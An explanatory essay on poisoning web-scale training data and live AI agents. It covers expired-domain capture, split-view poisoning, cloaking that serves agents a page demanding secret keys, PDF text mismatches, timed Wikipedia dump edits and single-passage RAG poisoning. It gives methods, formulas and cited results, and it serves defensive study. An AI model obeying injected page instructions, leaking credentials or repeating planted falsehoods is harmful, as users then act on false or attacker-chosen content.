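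A trusted-domain list gives only partial protection here. The vendor still owns its domain, wrote the file and serves the same text to everyone, so conditions (a), (b) and (c) all hold for the file. If the agent's software enforces the list on every request, it will block any unlisted domain named in the file. But the package comes from the public registry, which a developer usually has to allow if they want an agent to install software. Allowing the registry allows packages from everyone who publishes there, including someone who has just claimed the missing name. The infection also requires that the agent has permission to run installation commands, because an agent that can only read could only repeat the bad advice.

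Agent skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task, have the same weakness. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that skill authors had used made-up web addresses in their examples, and that the security company Manifold Security found some of those domains now redirected visitors to scams. The same domains appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects depended on who was visiting, so a reviewer could easily miss them.

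Owners of unused domains have begun to address agents directly. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* analyses more than 584,000 llms.txt files and finds that 2.54%, or nearly 15,000, come from parked domains, which have an owner but no real site, and advertise those domains to agents. A small share of all the files contain instructions aimed at the model reading them.

### Citations on Wikipedia

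A Wikipedia article can lead an agent to a captured domain without any change to the article. For example, an editor cites a local newspaper's website, the newspaper closes, and a stranger registers its domain. The citation still has the same title, date and address, but an agent checking the article's claim now reads the stranger's page, which may confirm the claim, contradict it or contain instructions for the agent.

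Wikipedia's editors call such an address "usurped". The English-language edition's citation templates, the forms editors fill in to produce footnotes, have a field for a link's status. If an editor supplies an archived copy and marks the link as dead, the footnote links to the copy first and then to the original address. Marking the link as usurped removes the link to the original. Editors can also blacklist a domain, which prevents people from adding new links to it.

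Someone first has to notice that the domain has changed hands. Bots check Wikipedia for broken links and add archived copies, but a captured domain may return a working page, so a test for errors would miss it. The usurped address also stays in the article's source text because the template requires it. A human reader cannot click on it, but an agent that reads the source text instead of the finished page could still extract the address and fetch it.

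A strict list that contained Wikipedia but not the newspaper would block that fetch, so the agent could not check the citation, which is a real loss for a research tool. A developer could fix this by adding frequently cited newspapers and journals to the list, but any of their domains might later lapse.

### Addresses that models invent

Language models sometimes invent web addresses. Security researchers often discuss these alongside expired domains because an attacker can register either. But an invented domain has no trust left over from a previous owner, so its credibility comes entirely from the model that suggested it.

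Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied these names by sending 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, inexpensive models released in 2025. It collected 2.1 million addresses, of which 0.61% were already known to be malicious. The researchers had designed the prompts to exploit the models' known weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

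Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains. That is hard to reconcile with its finding of about 87,630 addresses in which the model had made up the whole domain, because each address contains only one domain. The lower figure is the safer upper limit on the number of unregistered domains.

The researchers also found that attackers registered some of the predicted names 18 to 51 days after the models produced them. In one case, a criminal used an AI coding assistant to build a phishing site on a domain that Unit 42 had flagged 23 days earlier. The timing shows that models can predict which names criminals will want, but the criminals may not have got the idea from a model, since a fraudster would think of a plausible variation on a bank's name anyway.

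Live search changes the kind of address a user is likely to be given. In a 2025 test described in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, found that 28 of 97 domains suggested by a model were unregistered, parked or inactive. In June 2026, it asked AI search assistants questions such as how to log in to a brand's website, and *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of the answers. Those links led to working sites that attackers controlled, not to addresses the assistants had made up.

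## Split-view poisoning, in which the page reviewed differs from the page later read

A page can change after someone reviews it, whether or not its domain has lapsed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named attacks that exploit this "split-view poisoning" in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a study of the huge image collections that developers use to train AI models.

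### Addresses without content

For many of these collections, the maintainer publishes only a list of pairs (url, c), where url is the address of an image and c is its label or caption. Storing billions of images is expensive, and copyright or privacy rules may prevent the maintainer from republishing them. Anyone who wants the images has to fetch each one from the site that hosts it.

The caption is recorded when the maintainer collects an image, but anyone who fetches the image later gets whatever the server returns at that time. If an attacker gains control of the address after the image is collected, every later download pairs the attacker's image with the original caption. The attacker cannot edit captions or add addresses to the list, but does not need to know when anyone will download the image.

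The simplest way to gain control is to buy an expired domain. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups returned a "does not exist" response, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains |
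|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% |

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, although the share in COYO-700M was twice that in the older LAION-400M. In LAION-2B-en, a share of only 0.29% is still nearly seven million images.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing their paper, so they could test it on its release day, 30 August 2022. Domains costing less than $1,000 in total already held 0.1% of its images. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the domains collected first to lapse.

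### Who was still downloading

Poisoning an old dataset harms only people who download it afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading old datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022 they ran a server that logged every request to these domains and answered each image request with a "not found" error. The server received about 15 million requests a month.

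Much of that traffic came from ordinary crawlers and other visitors. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses.

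The order of the requests supports the count. Most downloaders requested images in the same random order as the published list, and it is hard to see why anyone not using the list would have done so.

The team also looked for past attacks, which would show up as domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images whose originals they had, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, and the researchers found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. This is some evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack, but the sample could easily have missed a small attack on a few domains.

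### A thousand images

Controlling some of a dataset's images helps an attacker only if those images change what the model learns. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy. They replaced each label's 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture and trained a model on the altered dataset. For six of the ten labels, the model classified the unrelated picture under the chosen label. Each attack altered about 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten together would have cost no more than $1,000.

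The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, such as content hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. The researchers replied that nearly everybody had left these checks out, and that three new datasets had appeared without them even after the paper was public. The reviewers were right that the remedy was well known, but that did little to protect people downloading datasets without it. Trusted-domain lists also lack these checks.

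### From training sets to live reading

A list of trusted addresses whose pages an agent reads live has the same structure as an image dataset. The reviewer approves a site at time t, and the agent reads a page there at a later time t′. The page can change in between while the site keeps its "trusted" label, so condition (c), described earlier, fails.

The attack is easier in some ways against an agent than against a training set. Teaching a model one false association took 1,000 images, because each image was a tiny part of its training data. An agent that looks up a drug dose may read only one page about it. The attacker also writes all the text on that page, but could not change the captions in the image datasets.

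The attack can still fail on a given read, because the agent may not choose the altered page, or may compare it with other sources or with what it learned in training. Most of Chen and colleagues' attacks with fabricated pages failed, although those pages had unfamiliar addresses.

An attacker can also remove the evidence by restoring the page after the agent has read it. If the page gives a wrong dose for only one afternoon, a user who follows the agent's citation the next day finds the correct dose and may conclude that the agent made the wrong one up. A poisoned image, by contrast, stays on the disk of whoever downloaded it, where somebody may later find it.

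To settle the matter, an investigator needs the text that the agent received. Anthropic's fetch tool returns that text to the developer, who can save it. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a field listing every address the model consulted, and Google Cloud's *URL context* describes one that gives each address and whether the retrieval worked. These addresses are little help once the page has changed back.

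The percentages from the image datasets do not apply to trusted-domain lists, because nobody had vetted the image hosts individually and many were presumably minor sites. The lapse rate among Maven Central's publishers is probably a better guide for lists with many small owners.

For agents that click and buy as well as read, the gap can be just seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines the time between an agent capturing a page and acting on it. While the model decides what to do, the page's scripts can still change the page, and browsers offer no standard way to freeze it. The paper proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before each action, which shortens the gap but does not close it.

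### When the search tool reads a stored copy

The agent may be reading a stored copy of the page instead of the live one. Search companies keep such copies, and their tools often return them because it is faster. The time when the company made the copy, s, therefore also matters. The reviewer saw the page at t, and the agent answers at t′ with text from s.

Companies differ in when they use stored text. Google Cloud first looks for the page in Google's index, fetches it live only if it isn't there, and warns that some information may be stale. OpenAI searches the live internet unless the developer restricts it to saved content. Anthropic manages its cache automatically and attaches a retrieval time to each result. That time would reveal an old copy only if it records when the copy was made.

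Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a developer asked Claude about the limits on tables in Slack messages. Claude cited the correct page but gave a maximum of 101 rows, while the live page said 201. Other Claude models gave the same answer. The developer thought a cached copy was the most likely cause, and discovered the mistake only because ChatGPT gave a different answer.

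A stored copy made before someone tampers with a page protects the agent for as long as the tool keeps using it, but one made during the attack preserves the false text even after the owner has repaired the page. An attacker who can predict when the copy will be made needs to control the page only briefly. The attack on Wikipedia snapshots in the same paper by Carlini and colleagues relies on this.

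Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found that stored text can be hard to withdraw. They set up 20 websites, each with ten blanks in its text, such as a person's home town, and filled the blanks with a different set of words for each program that visited. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the words in the answers to identify which visitor's copy each chatbot had read. Taking a site offline largely failed to keep its content out of the answers once a search engine or chatbot company had indexed it. An owner who corrects a poisoned page may therefore have to wait for every stored copy to be refreshed.

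### One page for people and another for agents

In the attacks described so far, the reviewer and the agent see different text because they visit at different times. A server can also send them different text at the same moment. This is called cloaking, and search engines have long fought sites that use it to show one page to crawlers and another to people.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) applies cloaking to AI agents. The server checks each visitor for signs of automation, such as a declared bot name, an IP address in a data centre, or traces left by software that controls a browser. It sends the attacker's page to visitors that look like agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including visitors it cannot identify.

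To test the idea, Zychlinski built a site with documentation for programmers. People saw the ordinary documentation, while agents saw a demand to authenticate themselves with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor with all three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This shows that the attack can work, but a test of one tool and three models from 2025 is little evidence of how often current agents would fall for it.

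An attacker can serve AI tools false statements as well as planted instructions. *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test in which SPLX, an AI security company, asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to score five invented job applicants from their online résumés. One applicant's site showed AI tools a résumé with grander titles and achievements than the one it showed people. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people saw, she scored 26 and came last.

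SPLX supplied the second set of résumés as local files, so both the text and the delivery method changed. The delivery method probably made no difference, because the other four applicants got exactly the same scores both times. SPLX sells protection against such attacks and reports only this one comparison, but the result is not surprising because the mechanism is simple. Seiden and colleagues found supporting evidence on a larger scale, as text that their sites had served to a single visitor reached chatbots' answers.

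### How well a site can recognise an agent

Cloaking depends on telling agents from people. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested whether sites can do this by sending six web agents to sites they had built, between January and May 2026. By combining data on each agent's network connection, request headers and browser properties, they could distinguish all six from human visitors and from one another. Their human baseline came from their own machines, so a real site with more varied visitors might make more mistakes.

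A careful attacker would serve the altered page only to visitors that are clearly agents, because a person who received it might notice and report it. If the server mistakenly sends an agent the harmless page, the attacker only misses an opportunity.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports a more mixed result for seven agents that operate a browser. Browser properties were of little use when several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. A commercial bot detector from Cloudflare detected only one of the seven. A server can observe behaviour only after the first page has loaded, so it cannot use behaviour to choose what to send first, although a script could change the page later. Many chatbots fetch text with simple tools that neither type nor scroll, so a server has to recognise them by other means.

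Zychlinski recommends that agents defend themselves by varying their browser properties to blend in with human visitors. But Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth measures often made agents easier to detect; a badly matched disguise can stand out more than no disguise.

### Why a human spot check fails

Checking a page more often helps catch ordinary changes over time, since a daily check leaves an attacker less than a day before the next one. Cloaking defeats this because the server sends the harmless version to a person using an ordinary browser on every visit, even in the same second that it sends an agent the poisoned one. A user who clicks on the agent's citation also sees the harmless version. Conventional security crawlers may see it too, since the server can recognise them and treat them like people.

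A useful check has to examine the text the agent received. The reviewer can read the saved text or fetch the page again with the same tool. Pretending to be the agent is less reliable. Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots often repeated text served only to search engines' crawlers, so a reviewer who imitated a chatbot company's own bot could see the wrong copy. A site that can tell agents apart could also show a clean page to the product the reviewer tests and an altered page to another product.

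The owner of a well-chosen site has little reason to cloak it, so the danger for a trusted-domain list lies mostly in captured domains. A buyer could restore the old pages for human visitors and change a few facts only in the version for agents. Zychlinski and SPLX both used sites they had built themselves, so their results show that such an attack is feasible, but not that anyone has tried it on a trusted site.

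People and agents can also see different text when the server sends them the same page. Anthropic states that its fetch tool does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser. If a site loads a warning or correction with JavaScript, the agent would probably miss text that a person would see.

### One file with two texts

A person and a model can read different text in the same PDF. The format stores the shapes drawn on the page separately from the information that software uses to extract text. The two normally match, but the standard doesn't require it. A file can display one letter and map it to another, so the page looks normal but the extracted text is different.

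Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make what a person sees differ from what a model reads, and tested them on seven commercial AI services. Every service was exposed to at least 12 of them, and the worst to 21. Some methods hide extra text that a filter might find. Others leave every word visible and change only what the software extracts, so a filter has no hidden text to remove. If the file was already deceptive when the reviewer approved it, a content hash would not help either, because the agent receives the same file.

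The researchers uploaded their files directly to the services. They did not test agents that fetch a PDF from the web and extract its text, as Anthropic's tool does, but such agents may well have the same weakness. The weakness would matter most on trusted sites that host other people's documents, such as a repository of research papers, where the site's owner may never have compared the two texts.

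Exposure depended mainly on the software that prepares the file, and less on the model. A service that reads each page as an image should get the same content a person sees, but this protection can be partial. In one commercial chat service, Liu and Ming found signs of the extracted text with longer PDFs but not with short ones.

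## Wikipedia edits timed to enter a snapshot

Anyone can vandalise most Wikipedia articles, but other editors usually undo the damage within minutes, so later readers see the correct text. But a snapshot taken before the correction preserves the false text for everyone who downloads it.

A malicious edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a Wikipedia snapshot (a stored copy of the site taken at a given time). Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could do much better than chance, because Wikipedia made its snapshots on a published schedule and in a predictable order. In this attack, which they called frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before it is copied, so editors reverse the change too late to keep it out of the snapshot.

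Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, an attacker who edits Wikipedia never owns the domain. A content hash would confirm that the resulting file, including the attacker's false sentence, is exactly what Wikipedia published.

### The dump process in 2022

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and offers snapshots, known as dumps, instead. Developers training a model on Wikipedia therefore normally start from a dump. The instructions for reproducing BERT, an influential early language model, include downloading the latest one.

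When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, English Wikipedia produced a dump on the 1st and 20th of each month. The system sorted the articles by ID number, divided them into blocks, and gave each block to a separate job. The jobs ran in parallel, each copying its articles from the lowest ID to the highest. The whole run took nearly a day.

A dump therefore captured different articles at different times. An edit made at noon could be included if its article came late in a block, while a 10 a.m. edit to an article near the start of a block might have to wait for the next dump. The attacker had to know both when the dump began and when a job would reach the particular article.

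### Predicting when a job reaches an article

Wikipedia's operators published live statistics on each dump, including its start time, and the jobs worked at nearly the same speed from one dump to the next. If a job reached an article eight hours into the last dump, it would probably reach it about eight hours into the next one. In symbols:

s ≈ b + (s′ − b′)

Here b is the time when the new dump starts, and s is the time when it copies the article. The corresponding times for the previous dump are b′ and s′.

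The start times are public, but the dumps do not list s′, the time at which a job copied each article. The researchers recovered it from Wikipedia's edit records, which timestamp every edit. The job must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that is missing. For a single article, those two edits are often several days apart, which is far too imprecise. But a job copies its articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap.

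In a hypothetical example, the previous dump began at 06:00 on 20 May, and the attacker wants to know when it copied a certain article.

- An article slightly earlier in the same block received an edit at 14:10, and the dump contains that edit. The job had not yet reached that article at 14:10, so it copied the target after 14:10.
- An article slightly later in the block received an edit at 14:50, and the dump lacks it. The job had already passed that article by 14:50, so it copied the target before 14:50.

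The middle of that window is 14:30, eight and a half hours after the start. If the next dump begins at 08:00 on 1 June, it should reach the target at about 16:30.

Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through the windows for each job instead of using midpoints. Their estimate for an article could be off by at most 27 minutes on average, which is the distance from the estimate to the farther end of the article's window. Projecting from one dump to the next added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases. The projected times tended to be slightly late because each dump ran a little faster than the one before.

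### How long bad edits last

The attacker also needs the edit to survive until the snapshot job reaches the article. The researchers considered it unethical to vandalise articles and time the response, so they made no edits and estimated survival from past ones. They searched the comments on every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for words that mark a reversion, such as "rv". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it and measured the time between the two.

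| Time since the edit | Share of reversions still to come |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Half of the reversions came within five minutes, and the rate then slowed. An edit that had lasted half an hour had roughly a nine in ten chance of lasting the full hour. This helps an attacker who cannot predict the copying time exactly, because making the edit an hour ahead instead of half an hour only slightly lowers its chance of surviving until the copy.

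The researchers also give an average reversion time of 2.5 hours. That looks too low, because if a tenth of the reversions took more than a day, those alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average.

The method probably underestimates how long false text lasts. If the vandalism came several edits before the reversion, the researchers counted from a later, harmless edit. Text that nobody ever reverted doesn't appear in the data, and a plausible wrong date is more likely to go unnoticed than an obscenity. But editors also revert clumsy or disputed edits that are not vandalism, and these may last longer than an obvious attack would.

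### Two ways to miss

A timed edit fails if it is made after the snapshot job has copied the article, or if an editor reverts it before then. Making the edit earlier reduces the first risk but increases the second.

Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks in a formula. Suppose the attacker edits every article at its predicted copying time plus an adjustment a, which is negative if the edit comes before the predicted time. The share of edits that enter the dump is then at least

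A(a) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − Rᵢ) × (1 − Lᵢ)

where N is the number of articles and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. For article i, Rᵢ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before the job copies the article. Lᵢ is 1 if the edit is too late and 0 if it is in time. In words, an edit counts only if it arrives before the copying, and it then counts in proportion to its chance of lasting until the copying. A(a) is the average over all articles.

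Nobody outside Wikipedia knows exactly when a page is copied, even afterwards, so the researchers counted edits conservatively. An edit had to be made by the earliest possible copying time and last until the latest possible one.

In the invented example, suppose the attacker edits the article at 16:00, half an hour before the predicted time. The records later show that the job copied the article sometime between 16:05 and 16:45. The edit was early enough, but it had to last 45 minutes to be sure of being copied. About a third of reverted edits last that long, so this article adds about one third to the sum. An edit at 16:10 would have added nothing, even though the job might not have copied the article until 16:40.

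With the best value of a, the formula gives 0.065, which means that about 6.5% of timed edits would have entered the dump and an attacker could have poisoned at least that share of English Wikipedia articles.

The researchers' rougher calculation looks much more favourable to the attacker. They add the two half-hour errors, conclude that an edit would land within about an hour of the copying, and note that 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. The 6.5% figure is lower mainly because the formula counts any edit that might have been late as a failure, which is common for articles with wide windows. The true rate for a single well-timed edit is probably between 6.5% and 32%.

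The researchers chose the best adjustment in hindsight, which makes the attack look slightly more effective than it would be, although an attacker could get close to that adjustment by studying more past dumps. They also allowed only one attempt per article. An attacker targeting a single article could restore the false text after each reversion, which would raise the odds of it entering the snapshot until editors blocked the account or locked the page.

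An attacker could not realistically poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. It has more than six million articles, so the attacker would have to get about 400,000 false edits into a single dump, and rate limits and IP bans would stop the attempt long before that. These obstacles matter much less if the attacker targets only one or a few articles.

### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for Wikipedia editions in 35 other languages. The share of articles that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

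The researchers attribute the greater vulnerability of small editions mostly to timing rather than to having fewer editors on watch. A smaller edition takes less time to copy, so predictions of when a job will reach an article tend to be off by less. Small editions also change less between dumps, which keeps the copying speed steadier. Some larger editions, such as the Spanish and Italian, had figures close to the English one.

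An edition with a low figure may still be vulnerable. Slovak and Slovenian had some of the lowest figures, but the method needs frequent edits to determine the copying time precisely. Where edits are rare, the windows are wide, and the formula counts as failures many edits that might have succeeded. The comparison between editions is also rough because none of the researchers was an active Wikipedia contributor in any language, and they recognised only some of the words that editors use to mark reversions.

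### What has changed since

The researchers told the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, about the attack before publishing it, and suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each dump. Its staff acknowledged the weakness. The dump process has since changed, though apparently for other reasons.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, records a decision of 12 January 2026 to end the mid-month dump run. The run due on 20 January never started, and one user complained that this had broken existing workflows. The foundation also began publishing files from a new system and marked the old system's full-content files as deprecated. Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs visitors to the new files.

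An attacker now has one chance a month, instead of two, to get a false sentence into a dump. But a sentence that gets in stays in the newest dump for a whole month, up from at most 19 days under the old schedule.

The old system still exists, and a developer on the project said there was no plan to remove its "pages-articles" file, which contains articles and some supporting pages without their full edit history. Someone who wants Wikipedia's current text would naturally choose this file. The Wikimedia Foundation mentions no change to the order in which the old system copies articles, so the timing estimate may still work for this file, although Carlini and colleagues' figures are for 2022.

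According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the system builds the new files from a table of page histories in an internal data store. The old estimate depends on jobs working through the live articles in order, so it would not apply directly to these files. But if the system captures every article's text at the same known moment, an attacker could edit shortly before then without having to estimate anything. The foundation does not state when it captures each page's text.

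The Wikimedia Foundation has also built monthly checks that compare this data store with the full revision history of its wikis. The checks should find edits that the store has missed or recorded wrongly, but a vandal's edit would presumably pass because it is a real entry in the history.

With monthly dumps, an edit that lasts past the end of the month may enter the snapshot without careful timing. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia developer xcollazo (2026) reports a May 2026 query covering 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia wikis. Editors undid 55% of them within 48 hours and 13% only after more than a year. They undid 35% in a later calendar month than the one in which the edit was made.

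These reversals are much slower than those Carlini and colleagues measured on English Wikipedia, where about 90% came within a day. The two sets of figures differ in scope, because the query covers every time a page returned to the exact text of an earlier version, whatever the reason. It also includes the Wiktionary dictionaries, some of which had almost all their reversals in a later month. For vandalism on English Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide, even though they lean towards short times.

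### A dump as training data

The harm from a poisoned dump depends on how the dump is used. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in BERT's training data but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader collection. In a broad collection, a false sentence appears alongside many other texts on the same subject, so a model would probably learn nothing from a single edit.

Carlini and colleagues argue that 6.5% is far more than an attacker needs, because earlier attacks on models trained with images and captions needed to poison just 0.01% of the data. If the same threshold held for English Wikipedia, the attacker would need to poison more than 600 articles. At a success rate of 6.5%, that would take about 10,000 edits, all timed to the same dump. Bans would make this difficult, so a broad attack on training looks less practical than it does from the percentages alone. Changing what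 a model learns about one obscure subject might take far fewer edits, but the researchers did not test this by training a language model on a poisoned dump.

The risk is greater in languages with little other text online. Multilingual BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages, and multilingual training collections also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

False text can also spread through databases built from the dumps. DBpedia extracts facts from Wikipedia so that people can search them with structured queries, such as one for politicians who were gang members. One well-timed edit could add an innocent person to the results. Such databases may update less often than new dumps appear, so the error could last for months after an editor corrects the article.

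### Common Crawl

Many developers also train on the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that copies billions of web pages roughly once a month. Its July 2026 crawl ran from the 7th to the 25th and collected 2.14 billion pages. A vandal whose edit stays up for only a few minutes would find it hard to time it for when the crawler copies that page during a crawl of nearly three weeks.

An attacker who owns a page does not need to time an edit to a snapshot. In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who buys an expired domain that already appears in the archive, then waits for the crawler to return and copy the new content. No editor reviews the pages, so false text can enter every later crawl for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. The attacker can also add subdomains and links that lead the crawler to pages the old site never had. This attack resembles split-view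 poisoning more than frontrunning because it depends on lasting control of the domain rather than on timing.

The researchers did not carry out the attack, but searching ten years of the archive's index for suitable domains cost them only $0.84. The crawler seems to give lower priority to sites that repeatedly fail to return a working page, so a recently expired domain is more useful than one that has been dead for years. Domains the team had bought as early as 2020 received relatively few visits, but the team had set them to return errors, which may have kept the crawler away.

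The whole archive is too large to poison, but developers usually train on filtered selections, where a small amount of text makes up a larger share. One megabyte was about 2.5 billionths of the autumn 2022 crawl. If it passed the filters of CC-100, a multilingual collection drawn from the archive, it would make up about 0.001% of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

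### A dump as a retrieval store

Some agents search a private collection of documents instead of the web. To build such a collection from Wikipedia, a developer downloads a dump, cuts the articles into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the few passages that match it best and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

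A single passage can determine such an answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called CorruptRAG that adds just one false text for each question. They used three collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts each, two of them derived from Wikipedia. From each collection they drew 100 questions with short factual answers, and they chose a wrong answer to each question for the system to give. The system retrieved five texts per question.

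The attack succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases, depending on the collection, the model and which of two versions of the attack was used. The false text repeats the question, which makes it a close match for the search, and it was among the five retrieved texts at least 95% of the time. It also presents the correct answer as out of date, so that the model gives less weight to the other four texts. An earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded in 52% to 83% of cases when it was also limited to one text and had no inside knowledge of the search software.

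Extra correct text weakened the attack only a little. When Zhang and colleagues added five accurate texts for each question and had the system retrieve ten, the attack still worked 72% to 81% of the time. A filter that looked for explicit instructions caught at most a tenth of the false texts, although it cut the success rate of ordinary planted instructions to about 5%.

The researchers put their texts straight into the collections instead of editing Wikipedia and waiting for a dump. Neither they nor Carlini and colleagues tested the whole route from a timed edit to a wrong answer. A passage that opens with a question and then dismisses the accepted answer would look strange in an encyclopedia article, and an editor might remove it faster than average. The four models date from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, and some newer models may be harder to fool, as some were in Chen and colleagues'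 tests.

A real edit would have an advantage over the false texts in CorruptRAG because it can overwrite the correct sentence in the article. In CorruptRAG, the correct passages stay in the collection and compete with the false one. If the store contains no other passage on the subject, the model can correct the error only from what it learned in training. The edit could also be as small as a changed date, which would look no stranger than the original.

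An agent that reads the live article is exposed to the false passage only until someone repairs the article, but a retrieval store keeps the passage until the operator rebuilds the store from a later, clean dump. Under the present schedule, that takes at least about a month.

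## Edits to live reference and discussion pages that agents read

An edit to a live page reaches every agent that reads the page until somebody removes the edit, so the attacker doesn't need to time it to a snapshot. Removal can take more than a year on a page that few people watch.

In early 2025, Ron Stoner claimed to be the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a 1994 card game that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release, written by a language model, about his supposed victory in Munich. He then added a paragraph on the championship to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only his own site. The whole process took about twenty minutes. When he asked several chatbots who the champion was, they named him.

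The paragraph stayed up for more than a year, until Stoner published his account in April 2026 and someone removed it within minutes. Wikipedia's editors often reverse bad edits that quickly, but presumably few people check an old card game's article for tournament news.

Stoner picked the subject because few other sources covered it. He estimated that a search for the champion would turn up perhaps ten meaningful sources on the internet, and he knew of no real champion. The chatbots gave the only answer they could find. His test does not show that one edit would have made them drop a well-documented fact.

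### One source that looks like two

In this circular citation, the Wikipedia article repeated a claim from a site that had no evidence for it, and cited that site in a footnote. Readers who followed the footnote found the same claim there, so the two sources seemed to confirm each other.

Agreement between two sources is evidence only if the second would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. A newspaper that phones the game's publisher before printing a result meets that test. A Wikipedia paragraph that copies a press release would match it whether or not the tournament took place, so the paragraph adds no evidence, but an agent that counts sources would still count both.

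A strict trusted-domain list can make circular sourcing harder to detect because it can stop an agent from checking Wikipedia's citations. If the list includes Wikipedia but not 6nimmt.com, the agent can read the footnoted statement but cannot discover that the footnote leads to the champion's own press release.

Stoner suggests treating closely matching phrases as a sign that one source derives from the other. This would catch copies with little rewording, but a language model can reword a press release in seconds, so different wording is poor evidence that two sources are independent.

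### Whether the Wikipedia edit was needed

Stoner put up the website and the Wikipedia paragraph together and reports no test of the website alone, so the chatbots might have named him even without the Wikipedia paragraph.

Simon Willison raised this objection on the forum Hacker News, in SEJeff's thread *I won a championship that doesn't exist*. In September 2024 Willison had given the name "Teresa T" to a whale in Half Moon Bay harbour, California, using only a blog entry and the caption of a YouTube video. He writes that for a few weeks any chatbot with web search would confidently supply the name.

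The BBC journalist Thomas Germain got the same result in February 2026 with a single page. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a made-up championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating his claims. Anthropic's Claude did not present them as true. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the claims spread through live search, because developers do not retrain their models overnight.

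Germain also invented some traffic police famous for hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, and Google's AI Overview described two of the officers.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain by publishing an article that put her at the top of the hot dog ranking, but the chatbot kept naming him. Germain told Scientific American that the main reason was probably repetition. By then, his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the claim, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, a published correction can make a false claim seem better supported. But displacing an existing answer is also probably harder than filling a gap, and one failed attempt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

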